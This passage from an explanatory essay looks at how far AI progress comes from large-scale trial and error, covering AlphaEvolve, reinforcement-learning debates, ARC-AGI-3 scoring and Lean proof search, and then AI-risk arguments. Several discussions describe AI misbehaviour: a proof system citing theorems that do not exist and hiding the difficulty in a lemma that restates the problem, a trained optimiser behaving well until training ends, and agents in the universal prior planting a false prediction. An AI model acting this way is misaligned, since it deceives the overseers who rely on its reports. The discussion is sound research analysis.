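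To find out which parts of the system mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time and compared the results over the same computing budget. They did this for matrix multiplication and the problem of the touching spheres, with three runs of each version. In one version, the model always saw the original program instead of the improved ones. Others left out the background information in the prompt or used only a small language model. All of them did worse than the full system, so the same amount of computing achieved less when the guesses came from a weaker model or could not build on earlier ones.

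AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from the best language models available, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. Better models may not account for all of this roughly thousandfold reduction, because AlphaEvolve also gives the model more information and lets it rewrite whole files rather than a single function.

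However, counting only the language model's guesses leaves out most of the trials. For many of the mathematical problems, the programs AlphaEvolve evolved were search routines, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A routine that tested 10,000 arrangements of spheres a second would test ten million in that time, so a few thousand good guesses by the model could lead to tens of billions of cruder ones. In such cases, the model contributes a better way to search.

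### Does the evolution matter?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems to compare ShinkaEvolve, a similar system with public code, with two simpler methods. Random sampling repeatedly prompts the language model for a program, without showing it earlier attempts, and keeps the best result. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Every method used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and had a budget of $20 per problem.

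Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so a few of these results might change on a second run. But the evolutionary search clearly had no large advantage at this budget.

This seems to contradict the AlphaEvolve experiments, in which removing evolution worsened the results. The touching-spheres problem suggests how both findings could be right. In eleven dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 spheres and the plain methods 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. Building on earlier results may matter most in long searches for answers that no single guess is likely to reach.

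How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. One problem asks for the lowest possible value of a quantity. The record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both plain methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This second improvement was about 20 times as large as the first. In another test, ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs when its instructions contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

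*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) also describes this dependence on people. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

Random sampling from a language model is also far from blind. Each guess draws on what the model learned in training, though not on earlier guesses in the same search. Typing characters at random on the same $20 budget would not have produced a working program. This fits Donald Campbell's view that the stored results of earlier trials guide later ones.

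### Asking the same model again

The effect of extra guesses is easiest to see when one model answers the same exam questions many times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, using a fairly small mathematics model and the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American competition for school students. They counted a question as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called *pass@k*.

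| Attempts at each question | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 16.0% |
| 16 | 26.4% |
| 64 | 36.9% |
| 256 | 53.3% |

Without any change to the model, 256 attempts at each question solved seven times as many questions as one attempt. Nearly half of the 30 questions still went unsolved, because the model's chance of success was very small on some and much higher on others. If every question had been equally hard, with a 7.4 per cent chance of success on each attempt, then by the formula at the start of this section 256 attempts would almost certainly have solved all 30. More attempts help greatly with questions that the model already gets right occasionally, but very little with the rest.

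Some of the successes may also be due to luck. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Coding problems are less open to luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the right answer. A student with 256 different answers and no answer key has not solved the question. Without an answer key, one option is to choose the most common answer by majority vote, but this fails when only a rare attempt is right.

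### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers also use checkable answers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This is also trial and error, but it changes the model itself, which needs fewer attempts afterwards.

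Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about what reinforcement learning achieves. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

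An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises its success on A to 90 per cent but eliminates the unusual approach that worked on B.

| Attempts at each problem | Average solved before training | Average solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
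| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found further signs that training had mainly made existing good guesses more common. On one competition, the original model could solve almost every question that the trained model solved. For two questions, they also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that the probability was already high. They checked by hand whether the original models had reached correct answers by luck. For 24 of the 25 hardest questions that one of these models solved on a test of school arithmetic, at least one of its answers had correct reasoning.

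The result was different for *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation improved the model's results at every number of attempts. A small model can therefore learn new ways of reasoning that it may not come across in its own attempts.

The replies dispute how far this applies. Chen and colleagues argue that pass@256 is biased against reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it in 256. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can make the model's approaches less varied and stop it from solving other problems. In one of their runs, success with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent over the last three-quarters of training, while success with 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

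They also found that training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times. The overall figures hid these gains because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When Chen and colleagues shifted training towards problems the model had not yet solved, it answered 19 of the 30 AIME questions in 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the original. On three other tests, it equalled the original or beat it by less than half a percentage point. This is evidence that training can extend what a model solves, but the gain was small. The 256 failures also do not prove that the original model lacked the ability, because a problem it solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256.

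*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer case, in which a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. The original model never solved a maze with at least two turns, even in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10 per cent of those with two turns. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training narrows a model's range at first and can widen it if training continues long enough, so both sides are right about different stages.

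When every attempt at a problem fails, the usual methods have nothing to reinforce, as with the row of switches that scores only when all 20 are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum in which the model builds up to such problems from easier ones.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a good reason to think that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. One wrong step can ruin a long solution. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds in more than a third of its attempts. The model can then often solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

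Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain the right solution, so no training creates a solution that was strictly impossible before. Training changes how many attempts it takes to find one. Their finding that models lost some of their range remains important, but it comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used only models with 7 billion. Neither group's results show what much longer training does to the largest systems.

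### Games that count every move

The ARC tests began in 2019 to measure François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning of new skills. In the original version, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by brute force. The program searched combinations of handmade grid operations for one that fitted the examples. Entries of this kind dominated for the next three years. They were a small-scale version of the search for programs that reproduce the data, with people choosing the building blocks.

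ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, makes it harder to succeed by trying many candidates. It consists of simple games on a grid, with no instructions. The player can press a few keys or click on cells, and must work out what these actions do and how to win. The designers ran random players for a million steps to make sure that a player could not beat any level after the introductory one by luck.

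The score for a completed level depends on how many actions it took. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration. The maximum of 115 per cent stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the average.

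Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A player that completes only the first three can therefore score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent, however efficiently it plays. The overall test score is the average over all the games.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4 per cent. A total of 0.5 per cent therefore means the models finished hardly any levels beyond the easy opening ones.

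Scores were very different by November. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 per cent on the standard setup. A model that finished every level with the same efficiency would score 79 per cent if it took about 13 per cent more actions than the human baseline, and 70.3 per cent if it took about 19 per cent more. A real model may play some levels better than this and fail others.

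Blind trial and error within the games can't produce such scores. These models now learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as people need. This is strong evidence against the view that AI succeeds only by making vast numbers of attempts in the test environment.

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, though, so a model can consider and reject a thousand plans before each move without losing a point, like the thief who tries every combination on a simulated lock. This works only if the simulation is right, and the model must build it from a handful of observations. Building it is a considerable achievement, even if the planning that follows is a mechanical search.

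Trial and error during training may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers' models had practised on tasks resembling the older ARC tests, perhaps by generating millions of examples and learning from the solutions that passed a check. The new version's private games are deliberately different from its public ones, which makes such practice harder but not impossible. By Chollet's definition, such practice would count against a model.

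The setup can matter just as much. In an early experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a *harness*, which is software and instructions that researchers built around the model. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. The standard setup is therefore the better basis for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, and for judging how much of the efficiency comes from the models themselves.

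### Ideas and volume in mathematics

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested how far a search for proofs can go when a computer checks every step. Their Google DeepMind system writes proofs in Lean, a language in which an invalid step causes an error. They ran it on 353 open problems from a collection associated with Paul Erdős, allowing up to 3,000 rounds of work on each. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, but that many rounds were not enough to solve the other 344.

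The full system combined a language model with a specialised theorem prover and an evolutionary search. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a much simpler system on the nine problems the full one had solved. Several copies of the language model worked independently, each writing a proof, reading Lean's error messages and trying again. This solved all nine too, though it cost more on the harder ones. The test left out the problems the full system had failed to solve, so it can't show that the two are equally capable. But it suggests that most of the full system's ability came from a good language model and a reliable checker, and that the elaborate search mainly saved money.

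Evolutionary search is hard to apply to proofs because Lean gives no partial credit for an almost complete one. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper language model rank unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system used these rankings in place of partial credit to decide which proofs to develop.

Another AI proof, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, struck mathematicians with its approach. It settled a question that Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the question for years, said that since 1935 everyone had begun by translating such problems into probability. The model's proof skipped this step. Lichtman compared the approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of taste and convention. Terence Tao thought the proof revealed a closer connection between two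 areas of mathematics than anyone had previously spelled out.

That sounds like a good idea rather than a large search, and the proof came from a single run of the model. But people had been trying such models on hundreds of Erdős problems, and failed runs attract no comment. A searcher that doesn't share the experts' taste will also try approaches that they skip. Most will be bad, but a few will be good ones that nobody had looked at. Campbell's theory would predict this kind of novelty from variation and selection.

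The largest search so far produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. This total doesn't show how much of the work was trial and error. Volume was essential if the agents tried thousands of rival approaches, but if they divided one long proof among themselves, they worked more like a large staff.

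The argument over credit is partly about how much came from trying many candidates. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea had already ruled out most of the possibilities before the 10,000 agents started, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the agents found a promising route through an enormous space themselves. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can break down even without the outside force that OpenAI's solution relies on. Their success shows that mathematicians can still add a great deal to the machines' work by choosing its direction.

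### When nobody can check the answer

In almost all these cases, a program could tell good candidates from bad ones, which is why large numbers of guesses are useful. If one proof in 10,000 is correct and Lean can identify it, the other 9,999 use up only computing time. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 10,000 proofs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out that few open problems in mathematics require an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph. Most require a proof of a general statement. Formal languages such as Lean make trial and error possible on many more of these, because any problem that someone can state precisely is suitable.

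Even then, a search finds whatever the checker accepts, which may not be what people wanted. In two of the Erdős problems, the Lean version used a different meaning of "density" from the intended one, and the system proved the statement as written. It later solved the corrected versions too. When it failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a minor lemma that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. Lean did not accept these proofs as complete, though a tired human reader might have.

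Noisy scores cause a related problem. The candidate with the best score may just be the luckiest, and the more candidates a search tries, the more chances it has to pick a lucky one. Gideoni and colleagues used search systems to design procedures for answering competition questions with a language model. The accuracy of the winning procedures fell by more than 10 per cent on new questions, compared with about 5 per cent for a simple majority vote.

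Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The experiments suggest that one cause is how easily candidates can be tested. Developers can use extra computing to get better proofs or faster programs by sampling candidates, selecting among them and training on the successes. But the only way to test a business strategy or a new law may be to try it once in the world and wait several years.

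Language models can judge candidates where no exact check exists, as the cheaper model did when it ranked unfinished proofs. A bad ranking there only wasted effort, because Lean still checked the finished proofs. In an open-ended task with no such check, a bad ranking would determine the final answer.

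## Does the case for AI risk depend on calling optimisation intelligence?

A search that optimises the wrong score can do harm whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that the concept of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's output breaks into computers, builds molecular machines and kills everyone, he writes, "you are still dead", even if you had dismissed the machine as merely mechanical. Conversely, an AI that is weak at bringing about what it prefers can do little harm or good.

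An optimising process can be powerful in this sense without having good aims. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery wired with flexible cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. The cables would be strong evidence that a powerful optimising process produced them, even if the finder had no idea what the electricity was for.

### Power, time and opposition

Natural selection supports part of the claim. It has no foresight, and few people would call it intelligent, yet it produced the bacterium behind the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's population. But optimisation power alone is not enough to make the case for AI risk. A butterfly or a brain represents a vast number of bits of optimisation power, yet nobody worries that natural selection will outwit humanity over the next decade. Yudkowsky's measure of that power leaves out how long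 the process took and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

The worn lock shows how much opposition can matter. Suppose the thief who listens for clicks can make only five tries a night. The search takes 22 tries on average, so the thief gets in after about five nights. If the owner changes the combination every morning, the thief loses each night's progress and succeeds only by getting all four wheels right within five tries. The chance of that is 5 in 10,000 each night, exactly the same as for a thief who hears no clicks, so the average wait is 2,000 nights, or about five and a half years. A thief who could make 40 tries a night would get in on the first night whether or not the owner changed the combination every morning.

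Natural selection responds to opponents only after they have acted. Bacteria become resistant to a drug because the drug kills their competitors, and doctors can sometimes stay ahead by combining drugs or switching to a new one. An optimiser with a model of its opponents could prepare for a new drug before anyone used it.

Yudkowsky's claim therefore needs to be amended. An optimising process is dangerous to people if it can have large effects before they have time to notice and react. Efficiency, which is part of what he means by intelligence, still matters because an efficient optimiser can get more done in that time. The case for AI risk can be made without calling optimisation intelligence, but it has to include an argument that AI could be fast as well as powerful.

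### Kruel's searchlight

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Alexander Kruel questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2011 piece *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He compares intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know that they don't know. A brighter light reaches further, but each discovery may also be further away than the last. An explosion would require the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery, and Kruel sees no reason to assume that it would. If each improvement takes more resources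 than the one before, a rational machine might do better to use the intelligence it already has.

He grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution. It has goals, thinks ahead, experiments deliberately and copies other people's solutions, and it can reach a good design even when every intermediate step would be worse. But he thinks both intelligence and evolution depend on "dumb luck" for anything truly new. He considers even Einstein lucky to have lived when earlier discoveries had made his work possible.

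Those who try more often get lucky more often, so the role of luck does not settle the matter in Kruel's favour. One reader replied similarly that innovation is more common where there are more scientists with more time and better connections, and that machines could greatly increase all three.

Another reader supported Kruel's second point better than Kruel had. Some universities now employ more scientists than existed at any time in the nineteenth century, but scientists don't produce ideas as important as evolution or Maxwell's equations any more often. Better computers also require better circuit layouts and memory management, which involve problems that seem to become exponentially harder as they grow. The reader admitted that this holds for the worst cases, and that the cases engineers meet may be much easier.

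Some of Kruel's examples now look weak. He pointed out that no aircraft can match a dragonfly's manoeuvrability. Readers answered that the comparison is unfair because small things are stronger for their weight than large ones, and that cars, trains and ships beat animals at speed over long distances. Evolution has also produced nothing like an atomic bomb or a Moon rocket, and a technology can be decisive in the one way that matters even if it is worse than its natural counterpart in most others.

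Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did so by playing against itself, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Kruel expected general AI to require painstaking work on expert systems, each built for a narrow task, but the leading systems of 2026 are general models that learned from huge amounts of text. These models have also produced new mathematics, which weakens his claim that directed search can't produce anything new.

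None of this refutes his main argument, which is about whether improvements make further improvements easier. But one reader noted that AI could be dangerous either way. Even if returns diminish, an AI with a good model of the world could run on an enormous number of existing processors, each working far faster than a brain, and might be very destructive without ever improving itself.

### How much each improvement pays back

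Yudkowsky turns the dispute over self-improvement into a question about a single quantity, k, which he borrows from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. For an AI, k would be the improvement that results from reinvesting one unit of improvement. If the first round brings one unit and k stays constant, the total grows like this:

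| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

A k below 1 means self-improvement eventually stops, although it could still multiply the original gain by ten. Yudkowsky calls this case an "intelligence fizzle". One argument for it is that most search spaces are so large that computing power must double for each fixed gain in performance. If so, an AI that starts with 1,000 units of effort gains 9.97, and adding that to its effort raises the gain only to 9.98.

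Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence about the returns to natural selection, and engineers who start from a different design may face easier or harder steps. It is also no reason to think that k would stay constant as the easy improvements ran out.

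The value of k determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

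For an AI, rewriting its own software would be a fast round, and waiting for a new chip factory would be a slow one. Yudkowsky's fast scenario assumes that software and existing computers can provide enough improvement. If the improvements also require physical experiments, the same k would produce much slower growth.

### Do experiments set the pace?

After Richard Meadows explained why he had stopped worrying about superintelligent AI, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg discussed this question with him on their podcast. Part of the conversation appears on Deep Dish. Masrani argued that an AI that thinks quickly would add little, because a person with a laptop can already run through ideas at computer speed. He gave the example of sleep, whose purpose nobody knows for certain. A fast thinker could generate theories about it and simulate them, but would then have to recruit volunteers, build equipment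 and wait for shipping containers to cross the ocean.

Chugg agreed that experiments would be the ultimate bottleneck but rejected the comparison with a laptop, because people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, "at the speed of meat". He imagined a copy of the Earth where everyone had a silicon brain and thought enormously faster, and suggested that its societies would soon pull far ahead of ours. Masrani agreed, but still thought the invention of the computer had been the big step.

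Meadows sided with Chugg. In his view, a good follower of Popper should expect much of the progress to come from thinking. An AI that had read every book could work productively for a very long time before it needed another experiment.

Each of them is partly right. Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four on experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, it takes about two days, but the project still takes four years. That supports Masrani, since the project as a whole is only two and a half times faster. But if better thinking also makes half of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes two years. The value of extra thought therefore depends largely on how many failed experiments it can prevent.

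Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, doubts that it can prevent them all, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much of what an inventor needs to know to make a device work at the first attempt. Constantin also admits there to having seriously underrated the AI industry, for example by expecting that nobody would build AI-trained industrial robots.

How much all this limits an AI depends on the task:

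| Task | Where a trial takes place | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or winning at chess | In a computation | Computing power |
| Breaking into a program | In a copy of the program | Computing power, if the copy is accurate |
| Persuading people | In conversations | How many people answer, and how soon |
| Designing a drug | In a model, then in a laboratory and in patients | The model's accuracy and the length of clinical trials |
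| Reforming an economy | In the world, often only once | Years of waiting for results |

Yudkowsky's catastrophes combine tasks from different rows. In *Optimization*, the AI first breaks into computers, which it could practise on copies, and then builds molecular machines, which it couldn't practise that way. In the 2013 scenario, the AI learns to predict the structure of proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return the finished molecules within 72 hours. At that rate, if each experiment builds on the last, the AI can run only about 120 a year, however fast it thinks. It could run thousands of these series at once, but it would have to place thousands of orders, and Kruel expected people to become suspicious well before it had placed that many.

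The first part of the scenario has since happened. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but no molecular factories followed. Evidently, most of the work of building one remains even after a protein's shape is known.

The experiment bottleneck is therefore a good argument against a catastrophe that happens within a weekend and depends on new physical technology. It protects much less against an attacker who can practise on a perfect copy of the target, or when the necessary technology already exists.

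### Selection and control

The argument so far has treated an AI as a single optimiser, but training is a search, and the trained AI is what the search finds. The search and the trained AI may work in completely different ways. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, separates two meanings of "optimisation" in *Selection vs Control* (2019). In *selection*, a process can try any candidate, see how good it is and try another, and only the final choice counts. In *control*, a system gets only one path through the world, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try many flights and keep the best.

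The thief with a simulated lock has a selection problem, while a thief at the door who will set off an alarm after three wrong tries has a control problem. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, in bits, is easier to define for selection, because we can compare the chosen candidate with a random one. A missile flies only once, so to measure its optimisation power we have to decide which other flights were possible.

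Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program must play well move by move, which is control, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones, which is selection. Demski notes that searching within a model is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller, though the search can only be as good as the model, and the controller has to succeed in the real world. Designers also often use selection to find a controller, for example by training a robot's neural network in a physics simulator.

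A powerful controller can work without searching through options. A thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the temperature, without comparing possible futures. Demski describes plants as something like very complicated thermostats, which achieve difficult goals in difficult environments although nothing in them appears to represent a target. A missile may calculate its course from a formula instead of searching for one. So if developers found an AI by trying many candidates, that doesn't show that the AI itself searches.

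### When the search finds another searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, considers the case in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. In a definition that Demski quotes, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. A trained system that meets the definition is an *inner optimiser*, or "mesa-optimiser" in the paper's terms.

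The danger is that the inner optimiser's objective may differ from the one its training rewarded. Suppose developers reward a robot for reaching a charger, and every charger in training has a green light. One robot might learn a fixed sequence of turns, while another might learn to plan routes to green lights. Both earn full reward in training. In a new building with green exit signs, the first robot bumps into walls, while the second plans a route to an exit sign instead of a charger and gets around obstacles on the way.

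A more capable system might also understand that it is in training and behave well until the training ends. Demski associates this kind of betrayal mainly with systems that plan explicitly. A controller without internal search could still do severe damage, but probably not by planning to deceive anyone. Demski adds that nobody understands inner optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

Requiring an explicit objective may be too strict. One commenter on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a forum post about the definition, gives the example of code that repeatedly replaces y with y × (1.5 − xy²/2). If x is 4 and y starts at 0.3, the next values are 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, and they approach 0.5, which is 1/√4. The code finds the best answer to a problem that isn't written anywhere in it. Someone inspecting a trained network for a written goal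 could miss an optimiser of this kind.

### What human evolution shows

Natural selection is the only known case of a search without foresight producing systems that plan. It favoured genes that spread, but people care about friendship, love and beauty, and many use contraception. Once people had language and technology, their abilities grew much faster than their genes could change. Some writers on AI risk expect a similar break in AI development, which they call a "sharp left turn". In this scenario, a system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas, and the methods that had kept its aims acceptable stop working.

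Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A brain that makes two small changes a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Before culture existed, nearly all of this learning died with the individual, and only the slight change in the species' genes remained. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through genes alone. On this account, the rapid growth came from humans finding a way to pass on what their brains were already learning quickly, rather than from a sudden large improvement in the brain's ability to learn.

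Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computing into training one large system and keep what it learns. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, they would have to create an inner learner whose goal makes no reference to human values, give it billions of times more resources than the process that trains it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to basing car safety advice on a company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps.

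*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* adds that evolution has no fixed target. In side-blotched lizards, the most common throat colour changes in a cycle, because the success of each colour depends on how common the others are. But the commenter with the line of code objected that any two things differ, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. AlphaZero's training also had a changing target, since its opponent was always the latest version of itself, and nobody doubts that this was optimisation. The post's author replied that the example had considerably weakened the argument.

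By the commenter's standard, Pope's objection is strong on the question of speed, because it removes the mechanism the comparison relies on. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or collected new data to train themselves in useful skills. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is a small step towards the first. Pope expects such gains to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks developers could study them in experiments as they happen.

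His account also suggests that the comparison would become relevant again if systems did most of their learning after training and could pass it on to their successors, because their position would then be more like that of humans with culture. A language model can learn the rules of a new game while playing it, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless something records it.

Whether a trained system could acquire aims of its own is a separate question. Human evolution shows that a search can produce planners whose aims differ from what it selected for, but one case can't show how often this happens. Pope denies that evolution is any evidence about AI. In his favour, training adjusts a neural network many times while it is learning, whereas selection made one adjustment per generation. However, frequent correction affects only the behaviour that training measures, and the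 robot that headed for green lights would have passed every check.

### Agents inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a similar worry about Solomonoff induction itself. The universal prior M gives weight to every program, including those that contain agents. He argued that some of these agents might deliberately influence M's predictions, and that the programs containing them might carry a large share of M's weight.

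*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the first step. A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there if the program runs for long enough. If its inhabitants work out that their laws are simple, they will realise that their universe has considerable weight in M and that their behaviour therefore affects M's predictions. Suppose someone in another universe uses M to decide which program to write and run next. The inhabitants of the simple universe would want that program to serve their interests. They could simulate the other universe, output exactly what the cameras there record for many years, and then output something false just before an important decision.

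This would work only if their program had a weight comparable to that of the true explanation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post by a former sceptic, gives a reason it might. The true program must describe the laws of physics and specify where in the universe the data come from. The agents' program must also describe a universe and identify its target, but the agents care only about places where someone makes decisions. They can ignore the insides of stars and clouds of dust, so their program needs less information to specify the location.

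Some invented numbers show how much depends on this saving:

| | True program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Finding the data or the target | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Where the agents write their output | – | 50 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 650 bits |

Nobody knows the real numbers, but with these lengths, the agents' program has 2^50 (about a thousand trillion) times the weight of the true one. If the agents needed 300 bits to find their target, the true program would instead have 2^50 times the weight of theirs.

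The theorems about M don't rule out such an attack. They limit M to about 700 mistakes on a 700-bit source, but the agents may need only one. A false prediction reduces or eliminates their program's weight, but only after the decision has been made.

The sceptic originally thought this wasn't an attack, because if the evidence really favours the hypothesis that someone is simulating our world, people should believe it too. The post abandons this defence because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. People know that any predictor must be somewhere with computers, so they would not penalise the true program for specifying such a place. M does penalise it, which gives the agents an undeserved advantage.

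Many things would still have to go right for the agents. Their universe must be simple and produce life early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. They must have enormous computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit. They may also have rivals trying the same thing. As time passes without interference, the hypothesis that they will interfere loses weight. They also couldn't tell from the working tape of Solomonoff's machine which events on it affect the output tape, so they would have to guess where to write. They could try many simple places at once, though each attempt would use some of their resources. The former sceptic now finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but guesses that M is probably not malign "in practice".

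No computer can run M, so the problem matters in practice only if it also affects approximations of M. One commenter on the post recommended a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The time limit would exclude almost any program that simulates a whole universe. Another commenter replied that a search over the remaining programs might find a good general predictor that had its own goals, and that it could predict accurately until a false answer served those goals. Such a program would be an inner optimiser that doesn't depend on another universe.

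### Intelligence and power

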